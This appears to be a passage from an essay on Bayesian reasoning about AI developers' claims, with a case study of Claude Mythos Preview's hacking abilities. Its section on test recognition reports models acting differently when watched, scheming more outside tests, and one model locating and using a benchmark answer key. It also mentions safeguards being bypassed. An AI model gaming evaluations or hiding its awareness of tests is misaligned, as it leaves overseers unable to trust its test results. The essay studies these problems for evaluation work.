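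Bovens and Hartmann found that two reports from one source can sometimes be better evidence than one report from each of two sources. If *r* and *a* are both 0.2, for example, the likelihood ratio is 7.3 for one source reporting twice and 5.1 for two sources reporting once each. A source that guesses would rarely say yes twice, so the second yes is good evidence that it isn't guessing. But *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) showed that varied sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones are systematically biased instead of random. Bias is the more realistic assumption for a company describing its own product, so an evaluator should usually prefer a new source to another statement from the same one.

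In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second piece of good news can even lower the probability of a claim. Suppose the claim is that a new model is a major advance. A major advance would pass each of several very hard tests 40% of the time, and an ordinary model 5% of the time. The developer is equally likely to report results reliably or to announce a pass 90% of the time whatever the result. One announced pass raises the probability of a major advance from 50% to 58%, but a second, on a different test, lowers it to 54%. Even a major advance would be unlikely to pass two such hard tests, so the second announcement makes it more likely that the developer announces passes regardless of the results.

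According to *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, the model still doesn't capture how a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument can start to look too good to be true. It would if it allowed reliable sources to make occasional mistakes. Suppose an honest tester who repeats a test gets the right answer 90% of the time, a biased one says yes 99% of the time whatever the truth, and the tester is equally likely to be either. Two yeses then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8, but twenty have a ratio of only 1.15, because an honest tester would probably have made a mistake by then. An evaluator who sees a record with no failures should therefore ask how failures would have come to light.

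### When a surprising claim costs a source its reputation

A report also changes how far the evaluator should trust its source. Suppose a source with a 50% chance of being reliable asserts a claim that has a prior of 1%, and an unreliable source would assert it half the time. In 1,000 such cases, the 500 reliable sources would assert the claim 5 times and the 500 unreliable ones 250 times. Only 5 of the 255 assertions come from reliable sources, so the probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to about 2%. The probability that the claim is true rises from 1% to about 3%.

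An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported this model as an account of how people revise their trust. But the model can be very unfair to an honest source with surprising news, for example because the prior is out of date. If the trend in public AI models justified a prior of 20%, trust should fall only to 29%.

It is probably also wrong to assume that an unreliable source would make this particular claim half the time. In this model, trust falls only if the claim's prior is lower than *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would assert it. Readers rightly believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, even though that number had a one-in-millions chance of being drawn, because a careless paper is very unlikely to print it by accident. If an unreliable source had only a 1% chance of asserting our 1% claim, trust would stay at 50% and the claim would rise to about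 50%. But a developer that exaggerates doesn't pick claims at random. It is much more likely to say "Our model can break into any browser" than to make up an odd, specific result that nobody would think to invent.

An evaluator can also keep distrusting a source after the reason for the distrust is gone. Suppose outsiders later confirm the 1% claim. Of the 7.5 true assertions in the 1,000 cases, 5 came from reliable sources, so trust should rise to 67%. An evaluator who had written down "2% reliable" and forgotten why would treat the confirmation as one correct answer from a dubious source and raise the figure only to 4%. A joint model avoids this error by tracking the claim and the source together. In practice, that means recording which unresolved claims the distrust came from.

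*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares ways of judging a source, including by whether its statements turn out to be true and by how well they fit what the listener already expects. In simulations where agents heard ten reports each, those that adjusted their trust according to fit were hardly more accurate than an agent that never adjusted it. If they began with mild trust and no knowledge of how often such claims are true, they also failed to notice when a source was systematically wrong. One claim that someone has checked is therefore a better guide to a developer's reliability than several judged only by how plausible they sound.

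### Signals that claimants learn to send

A ratio can also be right when someone measures it and wrong a year later. Suppose customers notice that developers who publish an outside tester's endorsement usually have strong models, and start to favour those developers. Weak developers then have a reason to find a friendly tester. Similarly, weak gangs in the ransom example bluffed more often when targets had more reason to believe them.

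An evaluator can spot this without knowing which developers are weak. A signal has lost most of its value if it spreads much faster than the ability it is supposed to indicate, because if a share *p* of developers are strong and a share *f* of all developers send the signal, at most *p*/*f* of the senders can be strong. If one developer in five is strong, an endorsement that 22% of developers publish could still be excellent evidence, but once 60% publish one, at most a third of them are strong.

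AI systems can adapt too, through training. Suppose a model that recognises tests writes in its reasoning that it is being tested 30% of the time, and one that doesn't recognise them never does. Ten test transcripts with no such remark would lower the probability that the model recognises tests from 50% to 3%. If the developer then trains the model in a way that cuts these remarks to 3% of the time, ten transcripts without one would lower the probability only from 50% to 42%.

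Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) list this in *The Evaluation Differential* as one way an audit can become less informative over time. They suggest holding back some checks and replacing them regularly, though secret checks are harder for the public to scrutinise. They also warn that developers may reword a claim until it passes, and suggest publishing the original beside the revised version. More generally, an evaluator should date every likelihood ratio and estimate it again after anyone starts rewarding the signal.

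### Models that recognise tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that behave differently when they are being tested. They define the Evaluation Differential as

$$\mathrm{ED}=P_T-P_D$$

where *P<sub>T</sub>* is how often a model does something in test-like conditions and *P<sub>D</sub>* is how often it does the same thing on the same tasks in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false.

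An average over tests and ordinary use can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. If both are weighted equally, a model that does something in every test and never in ordinary use has the same 50% average as a model that does it half the time everywhere. Most benchmarks can't reveal the difference either, because they contain no ordinary use.

The TRACE audit procedure starts by writing the claim in measurable form. The auditor then builds a version of the task that looks like ordinary use, checks whether people can tell it from the original, and looks for signs that the model can. Next, the auditor reruns the task in this version and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which matter. The audit narrows the claim rather than producing a new score. "The model can do this" still holds if the model did it once. "It does this 5% of the time" becomes weaker, and "it does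 this less than 10% of the time" may have to be withdrawn. If nobody can build a convincing ordinary version, the effect on the claim stays undetermined.

Vishwarupe and colleagues haven't yet run such an audit. They applied the framework to published cases, and none of those included a rerun in ordinary conditions:

- On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. The score may therefore overstate how well it would do for a user whose question has no answer key.
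- Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. It found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic did not report whether behavior changed as well.
- OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to scheme less, and covert actions became rarer in tests. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert actions became more common again. Some of the improvement therefore depended on recognising the test.

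The OpenAI and Apollo result is the strongest of these because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behavior change.

If we know how often a model recognises tests, we can at least limit how far the results could mislead us. Suppose a model recognises a share *ρ* of tests and behaves normally in the rest. Even if it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, its real rate of misbehaviour can't exceed *P<sub>T</sub>*/(1 − *ρ*), where *P<sub>T</sub>* is its rate of misbehaviour across all tests.

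| Share of tests recognised | Highest real rate consistent with 5% in tests |
|---|---|
| 16% | 6% |
| 26% | 7% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% or more | 100% |

So the model would have to recognise at least 80% of its tests for a real rate of 25% to look like 5%. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that the conclusion from the destructive-action test could be reversed. With 16% recognition, a reversal looks unlikely unless the measured rate was already close to the limit or Anthropic's method missed most of the recognition. The bound would also fail if the model was especially good at recognising the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave.

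Estimates of *ρ* depend greatly on the method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured it for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model, shown a transcript and asked whether it came from a test, classified 98.9–100% of traditional tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. References to being tested appeared in the model's own reasoning in only 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. A rate measured in tests is a decent guide to the real rate if *ρ* is near 27%, but hardly any guide if *ρ* is near 99%.

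Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into these two categories. The models' ranking scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests unprompted, but that holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

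In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that the ability to detect tests, the change in behavior and the ease of controlling it varied independently. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a detection score alone how much to discount a model's test results.

One outside evaluator decided the discount was too uncertain to estimate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that it declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The likelihood ratio of that refusal for whether the model is safe is probably close to 1, so it counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

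The most promising fix is to make tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, the model showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. This works for common behaviour, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, and few ordinary users ask for anything that requires the most dangerous abilities.

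### Ratios measured on older models

Williams and colleagues also tested whether evidence from earlier models carries over to new ones. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use, across several GPT-5 models. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the change in scores on these tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of behavior.

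For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates had not changed. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, including eight of the 11 where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An old figure can therefore be a good estimate until something changes, but the figure alone does not show when that has happened. The simulation also missed badly once, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2.

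The questions used to measure a model can also go out of date. Earlier researchers picked five questions that were good at revealing whether GPT-4.1 recognised a test, then put them to every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, some ranking scores rose by up to 0.08, while GPT-5.4's barely moved. Anyone who kept using the old questions would have underestimated some of the models because the questions suited them poorly.

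To allow for this, an evaluator can estimate the chance that an old ratio still applies. Suppose that on older models, a certain test result appeared 80% of the time when a capability was present and 5% of the time when it was absent, a ratio of 16. The evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that this holds for the new model. Otherwise, the result is 50% likely either way. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.5}{0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.5}=\frac{0.71}{0.185}\approx3.8$$

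A 30% doubt about the method cuts the ratio by three quarters. Taking a weighted average of the two ratios (16 and 1) would have given 11.5, which is wrong because the probabilities have to be averaged before dividing. The doubt has so much effect because, if the capability is absent, the result is far more likely to come from a broken test than from a working one. So it is often worth running the test on a few abilities the new model is already known to have or lack.

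### When every hypothesis is wrong

Enough data will correct a bad starting point only if the right answer is among the hypotheses being considered. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when it isn't. Under certain conditions, the probability gathers around whichever available hypotheses are closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse a hypothesis predicts the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much more complex models.

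Suppose an evaluator considers only two possibilities, that a model succeeds at a hacking task 50% of the time, as its developer says, or 10% of the time, as a critic says. The true rate is 35%. After 100 attempts and 35 successes, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{35}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{65}\approx 70\text{ million}$$

in the developer's favour. The evaluator is now practically certain of a claim that is false, and more attempts would only make it worse. The same would happen with any true rate above about 27%. At the exact balance point, the evaluator would swing for ever between near-certainty in the developer and near-certainty in the critic, which illustrates Berk's finding that the probabilities need not settle down at all.

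An evaluator can easily catch the mistake by checking whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data, not only whether it fits better than the alternative. A model that succeeds half the time would have only a 0.2% chance of 35 or fewer successes in 100 attempts.

A more systematic repair is to include "something else" as a hypothesis from the start. It has to make predictions, even vague ones, or no evidence could count for or against it. Here it could be that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If this hypothesis starts with a probability of 5% and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, its probability rises to 55% after the 35 successes, and to about 99% if the next 100 attempts go the same way.

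In the October browser example, suppose an evaluator had considered only two explanations, that the model worked alone or that the company made up the bugs. As Google released patches, the evaluator would have become almost certain that the model worked alone, because they had not considered that specialists might have guided it.

### Choosing between the repairs

Two other fixes need less modelling. An evaluator can use a range of ratios instead of one. If the ratio for the October announcement is somewhere between 1.5 and 10, the evaluator would report a probability of 27% to 71%, which is more honest than picking a figure in the middle. An evaluator can also shrink an update by raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of 0.5 turns a ratio of 16 into 4.

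| Repair | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model of source and claim | Repeated reports from a source with a short record | Needs an assumption about how unreliable sources behave |
| Range of ratios | Signals that claimants may have learned to send | The range may be too wide to settle a decision |
| Discounted update | Evidence that overlaps in ways nobody can trace | Enough evidence still overwhelms any fixed discount |
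| "Something else" hypothesis | Data that no hypothesis predicts well | Doesn't identify what the something else is |

Discounting can correct far too little for overlapping evidence. Ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 3 each multiply to 59,049, and raising that to the power of 0.5 reduces it only to 243. If the ten reports all repeat one source, the correct ratio is still 3. Discounting is a reasonable last resort when an evaluator knows that the evidence overlaps but not how. When the evaluator knows the cause of the overlap, modelling that cause is better.

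### Do these repairs allow any amount of doubt?

A developer might object that a sceptic can now dismiss any good test result by saying that the model recognised the test, that the method is out of date or that the truth is something nobody has thought of. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, also uses a Bayesian model to show that two people who choose different doubts can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

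Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on a claim. The developer says it is true and an outside tester says it is false. Ann thinks the developer is 90% likely to be reliable and the tester 10%, while Ben thinks the reverse. If unreliable sources answer at random, Ann ends up at 94% and Ben at 6%, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

Part of the reply is that a properly stated doubt can lose probability. If the model in the hacking example had succeeded 50 times out of 100, just as its developer predicted, the "something else" hypothesis would have fallen from 5% to about 1%. That hypothesis spread its probability over every possible result, so it gave 50 successes a lower probability than a hypothesis that specifically predicted 50. A sceptic whose "something else" hypothesis never becomes less probable, whatever the result, hasn't said what it predicts.

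Doubts about a method also apply whether its results are favourable or unfavourable. Someone who ignores a model's high score because the test is out of date can't cite a low score on the same test as proof that the model is weak. An evaluator can guard against this inconsistency by writing down how much to discount the test before seeing the result.

Neither rule would make Ann and Ben agree, since both could have written down their trust in advance. Learning whether the claim was true would help. Suppose it was, and the same two sources then disagree in the same way about another claim that starts at 50%. In this simple model, a reliable source is never wrong, so neither Ann nor Ben now gives the tester's word any weight. Ann puts the new claim at 97% and Ben puts it at 59%. Checking one claim has more than halved the gap between them.

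## Working through a real case: Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release. Evidence about the model appeared from March to June, so the case shows how an evaluator could have updated their probabilities using only what was public at each date. The measurements are real, but the probabilities and likelihood ratios assigned to the claims are invented.

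### Three claims in one announcement

The discovery claim is that Mythos Preview can find serious, previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software when given the source code and one short prompt. The lead claim is that Mythos Preview is at least six months ahead of the trend in earlier models at attacking software and networks. Anthropic gave no number of months, so the evaluator has to choose one. The danger claim is that putting the model on general sale in April would have done more harm than first giving defenders a few months with it.

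The discovery claim deserved a high prior, say 70%. Newport points out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws of this kind. The lead claim starts at 10%, because a six-month jump ahead of the trend is rare. The danger claim starts at 20%, because other recent models had gone on sale to the public without an obvious disaster.

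### The March leak

In late March, a misconfigured content system exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they included draft blog posts in which Anthropic called a new model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A spokesperson then told Fortune that the company considered the model "a step change".

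These leaked documents were drafts of a text meant for the public, so they deserve no more trust than an announcement, even if leaks can seem more candid. The phrase "step change" doesn't specify a task, and a developer might use it to describe any new flagship model. A ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems generous enough for the lead claim, and the ratios for the other two claims are close to 1.

Less flatteringly, the drafts also described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

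### The April announcement

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card and a technical post. The post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000 in total.

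Outsiders could inspect that flaw because the maintainers had fixed it. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of the undisclosed flaws, they published hashes of documents that they promised to release within 135 days of reporting each flaw. The discovery claim needs only a few examples, so a few old, confirmed flaws in heavily tested programs are still good evidence for it. The main doubt is whether the researchers helped the model more than they reported. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 6 raises the probability to between 82% and 94%.

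The main evidence for a lead was a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The 181 exploits therefore show that the model could exploit two flaws very reliably, not that it could exploit 90 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

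Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had been too impressed at first. In the early weeks of internal use, several people said the model had independently made a major research contribution. Each time Anthropic followed up, the contribution was real but smaller than they had thought, or of a different kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. An evaluator should expect the same error in early stories about hacking, and a ratio of 1.5 to 4 for the lead claim allows for that error.

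### What withholding the model was worth

Many readers treated Anthropic's decision to withhold the model as the best evidence that it was dangerous. Suppose Anthropic would withhold a model 60% of the time if the danger claim were true, and 20% of the time if it were false, perhaps for the publicity. The decision would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 20% prior that the claim is true to 43%.

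But Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to sell the model widely. R&D World, a trade magazine, argued that a shortage had probably influenced the decision. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, saying it needed the processors elsewhere. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and its chat service had been up only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If the shortage raises the chance of withholding a harmless model from 20% to 50%, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a 20% prior rises only to 23%.

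That correction probably goes too far, because a shortage would also make Anthropic more likely to withhold a dangerous model. Suppose a shortage alone prevents a release 37.5% of the time, and Anthropic otherwise decides as before. It then withholds a harmless model 50% of the time and a dangerous one 75% of the time:

$$\frac{0.375+0.625\times0.6}{0.375+0.625\times0.2}=\frac{0.75}{0.50}=1.5$$

The probability of the danger claim would rise to 27%. The leaked remark about serving costs had been public for nearly two weeks, so an evaluator could have made this calculation on the day of the announcement.

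Anthropic's rapid revenue growth didn't settle the matter either. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who noted that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. A company earning that much has less need of a publicity stunt, but it is also more likely to have run out of processors. If it has, it gives up little by withholding an expensive model, so the decision is a weak costly signal.

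Anthropic's safety policy also did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. If the policy had required this, Anthropic would have needed a test result that triggered the requirement, and withholding a harmless model would have been harder to explain.

The technical results are also evidence about how dangerous the model is, because a model that rarely produces a working exploit can't do much harm. If these results contribute a ratio between 1.25 and 2, and the decision to withhold the model contributes one between 1.2 and 3, the combined ratio for the day's evidence is between 1.5 and 6.

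### What the critics noticed

R&D World reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had criticized Anthropic for giving no false-positive rate and for not comparing the model with ordinary static-analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of mistake. Anthropic did say that expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls that figure "incomplete" because similar models also invent plausible flaws in correct code. The contractors saw reports that had already passed a filter, so their agreement can't show how many false alarms the filter removed.

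The missing false-alarm rate only slightly weakens the discovery claim, because most of the reported flaws involved memory errors, and a standard tool can automatically confirm that such an error is real. The rate matters more for judging how dangerous the model is. An attacker who has to sort hundreds of false alarms by hand needs expertise, while one who gets a tested exploit may not. The missing comparison with static analysis doesn't affect the lead claim, which compares the model with other AI models, but a company deciding whether to pay for the model would want it.

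A day after the announcement, Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, objected that the test had run without sandboxing, that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that the model was only incrementally better. He is right about the sandboxing, but Anthropic had disclosed it, so anyone who had already discounted the Firefox result for that reason has no reason to discount it again. The simplified set-up makes the second objection much weaker, since spotting a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. On the third objection, Newport compares scores of 83.1% and 66.6% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. The gain is 16.5 points, but it roughly halves the failure rate.

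### The first outside tests

Later in April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the first detailed results that did not come from Anthropic. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises.

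With only three completions, the difference between the models could be due to chance. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, all three successes in their 20 combined attempts would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it uses every attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

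The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has access. The model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The tests support the discovery claim more than the other two, because they show the model working through long tasks without Anthropic's researchers.

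OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, or slightly worse. A rival would be unlikely to come that close within weeks if Mythos Preview were six months ahead, although both companies might have jumped ahead of the trend together. An evaluator using a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 should have substantially cut the probability of the claimed six-month lead.

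GPT-5.5 was weaker evidence against the danger claim. OpenAI relied on safeguards that block dangerous requests, and AISI found a way around them in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing". He would have had reason to say so whether or not the danger was real, so the remark has a likelihood ratio near 1.

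### May: two disputes about trends

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours two months before the announcement. With a doubling time of four months, the trend would have reached 17 hours by April, and a model six months ahead of the trend would have reached 48 hours. METR's interval contains both figures, so its estimate is little evidence for or against the claimed lead. Forecasts based on much the same history had varied widely. Donahue had predicted 16 hours, while *Over eight months of progress in two* extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index to 87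 hours, assuming that the model's jump on that index would carry over in full to time horizons.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement over METR's graph by saying that it covers only software tasks. He also cited a graph from Naam that put Mythos Preview close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on Anthropic's version of that index, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend line.

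A reader of Todd's newsletter pointed out that both readings used the same data points, which came from Anthropic, so they are two interpretations of one source rather than a separate piece of evidence for each side. Because the index measures general ability, Marcus's argument is a good reply to claims of a leap in general intelligence, but it has little bearing on the narrower lead claim.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version from later in the model's training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An unchanged model would go from three successes to at least six by luck nearly one time in five, so Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is an important part of the evidence. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5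 were well above AISI's earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. AISI couldn't tell how far above, because Mythos Preview had solved AISI's six longest tasks every time.

Anthropic's partners had the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the weaker checkpoint had therefore understated Anthropic's lead.

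A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided evidence against Mythos Preview having a lead in finding flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how someone with access to the model ran it on curl's code and sent a report to Stenberg, who leads the project. The report contained one real vulnerability, of low severity, and Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the model found flaws better than earlier tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*, so there may have been little left to find. If a far better model would find two new flaws on average and a slightly better one would find 0.5, the chance of finding exactly one is 27% for the far better model and 30% for the slightly better one. The curl result shows that earlier AI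 tools were good, but it can't rule out that Mythos Preview was better.

### What June settled

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing, so the result covers that half of the lead claim. By Epoch AI's figures, there is a roughly 60% chance that the lead was at least six months and about a 95% chance that it was at least three. Because the index includes AISI's tests, an evaluator should replace the earlier estimate with this one instead of multiplying the two.

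It remained unproven that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The partners' reports do support the claim that Mythos Preview can find flaws. Mozilla, for example, judged it as good as elite human researchers.

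| Evidence | Discovery claim | Lead claim | Danger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| March: leak | ratio 1–1.2, now 70–74% | ratio 1.2–2, now 12–18% | ratio 1–1.2, now 20–23% |
| 7 April: announcement | ratio 2–6, now 82–94% | ratio 1.5–4, now 17–47% | ratio 1.5–6, now 27–64% |
| April: AISI's first tests | ratio 1.5–3, now 88–98% | ratio 1–2, now 17–64% | ratio 1.1–1.5, now 29–73% |
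| April: GPT-5.5 | ratio 1, still 88–98% | ratio 0.3–0.7, now 6–55% | ratio 0.5–1, now 17–73% |
| May: METR, AISI, curl | ratio 0.8–1.2, now 85–98% | ratio 1.2–2.5, now 7–76% | ratio 0.9–1.3, now 16–78% |
| June: Epoch AI, partners, later releases | ratio 2–5, now 92% to over 99% | replaced by about 60%, for exploits only | ratio 0.7–1.5, now 11–84% |

The ends of each range are the estimates of readers who are sceptical or trusting at every step, and few real evaluators would be so consistent. Yet both put the discovery claim above 90%, and later evidence supported it. The estimate for the lead claim depends mainly on how many months count as "large" and on whether the claim covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them. For exploits, a lead of some months is well supported, but a lead of six months is only somewhat more likely than not.

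Later events neither confirmed nor refuted the danger claim. Changing only the ratio for withholding from 3 to 1.2 lowers the top figure from 84% to 68%, and those events did little to show which ratio was right. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that exploit-writing was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release. That fits with where Epoch AI found the lead, but they were explaining a decision their own company had already made.

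Wider access to later models wasn't a clean test either. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as a version for general use with unprecedented limits on what users can do. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a routine of "scare, hype, release" that went back to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. But a developer that sincerely wanted time for patches and safeguards would also release a model later. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April without causing a catastrophe, but it was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that partners had, and it came with safeguards. Nobody saw what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April.

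These outcomes are a poor way to grade what people believed in the spring. Someone who lowered their probability for the lead claim to 10% after GPT-5.5 came out was responding sensibly to the published comparisons, even though the newer checkpoint later widened the gap. It is fairer to judge people on whether they used what was already public. The system card had disclosed that some outside testers worked with an early snapshot, which was a reason not to lower the probability further.

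## Reporting and acting on a belief that stays uncertain

By June, a sceptical reader could put the probability of the danger claim about Mythos Preview at 11%, and a trusting reader at 84%. They might still have agreed on what to do, because how likely a claim is to be true and whether to take a precaution are separate questions.

### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents a harm *H* that would follow if the claim were true. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability *p* of the claim multiplied by *H*. The precaution is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *C*, which means

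$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If the precaution costs 2 and the harm is 100, the threshold for acting is 2%. (The figures in these worked examples are all invented.) An evaluator who gives the claim a 5% chance of being true should take the precaution, because it costs 2 and prevents 5 in harm on average. The evaluator still thinks the claim is 95% likely to be false, and should say so if asked. The electricity company that believed a gang's claim but refused to pay also treated whether the claim was true and what to do about it as separate questions.

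*H* is the average harm if the claim is true, which can be much smaller than the worst case. If a capable model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 100, *H* is 10 and the threshold rises to 20%. Two people who seem to disagree about a model's abilities may instead disagree about the chance that a capable model causes harm. *C* also has to include what honest users lose, such as defenders whose work a safeguard interrupts.

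### Partial precautions and better evidence

If a precaution prevents only a share *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes *C*/(*eH*). A precaution that costs 2 and prevents 40% of a harm of 100 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 5%, so the evaluator whose probability is 5% is indifferent.

A precaution can pass this test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose one safeguard costs 2 and prevents half of a 100-unit harm, while another costs 10 and prevents 90% of it. The more expensive safeguard is better than nothing at probabilities above 11%. But it costs 8 more than the cheaper one and prevents only 40 more units of harm, so it is the better of the two only above 20%. At 15%, the evaluator should choose the cheaper one.

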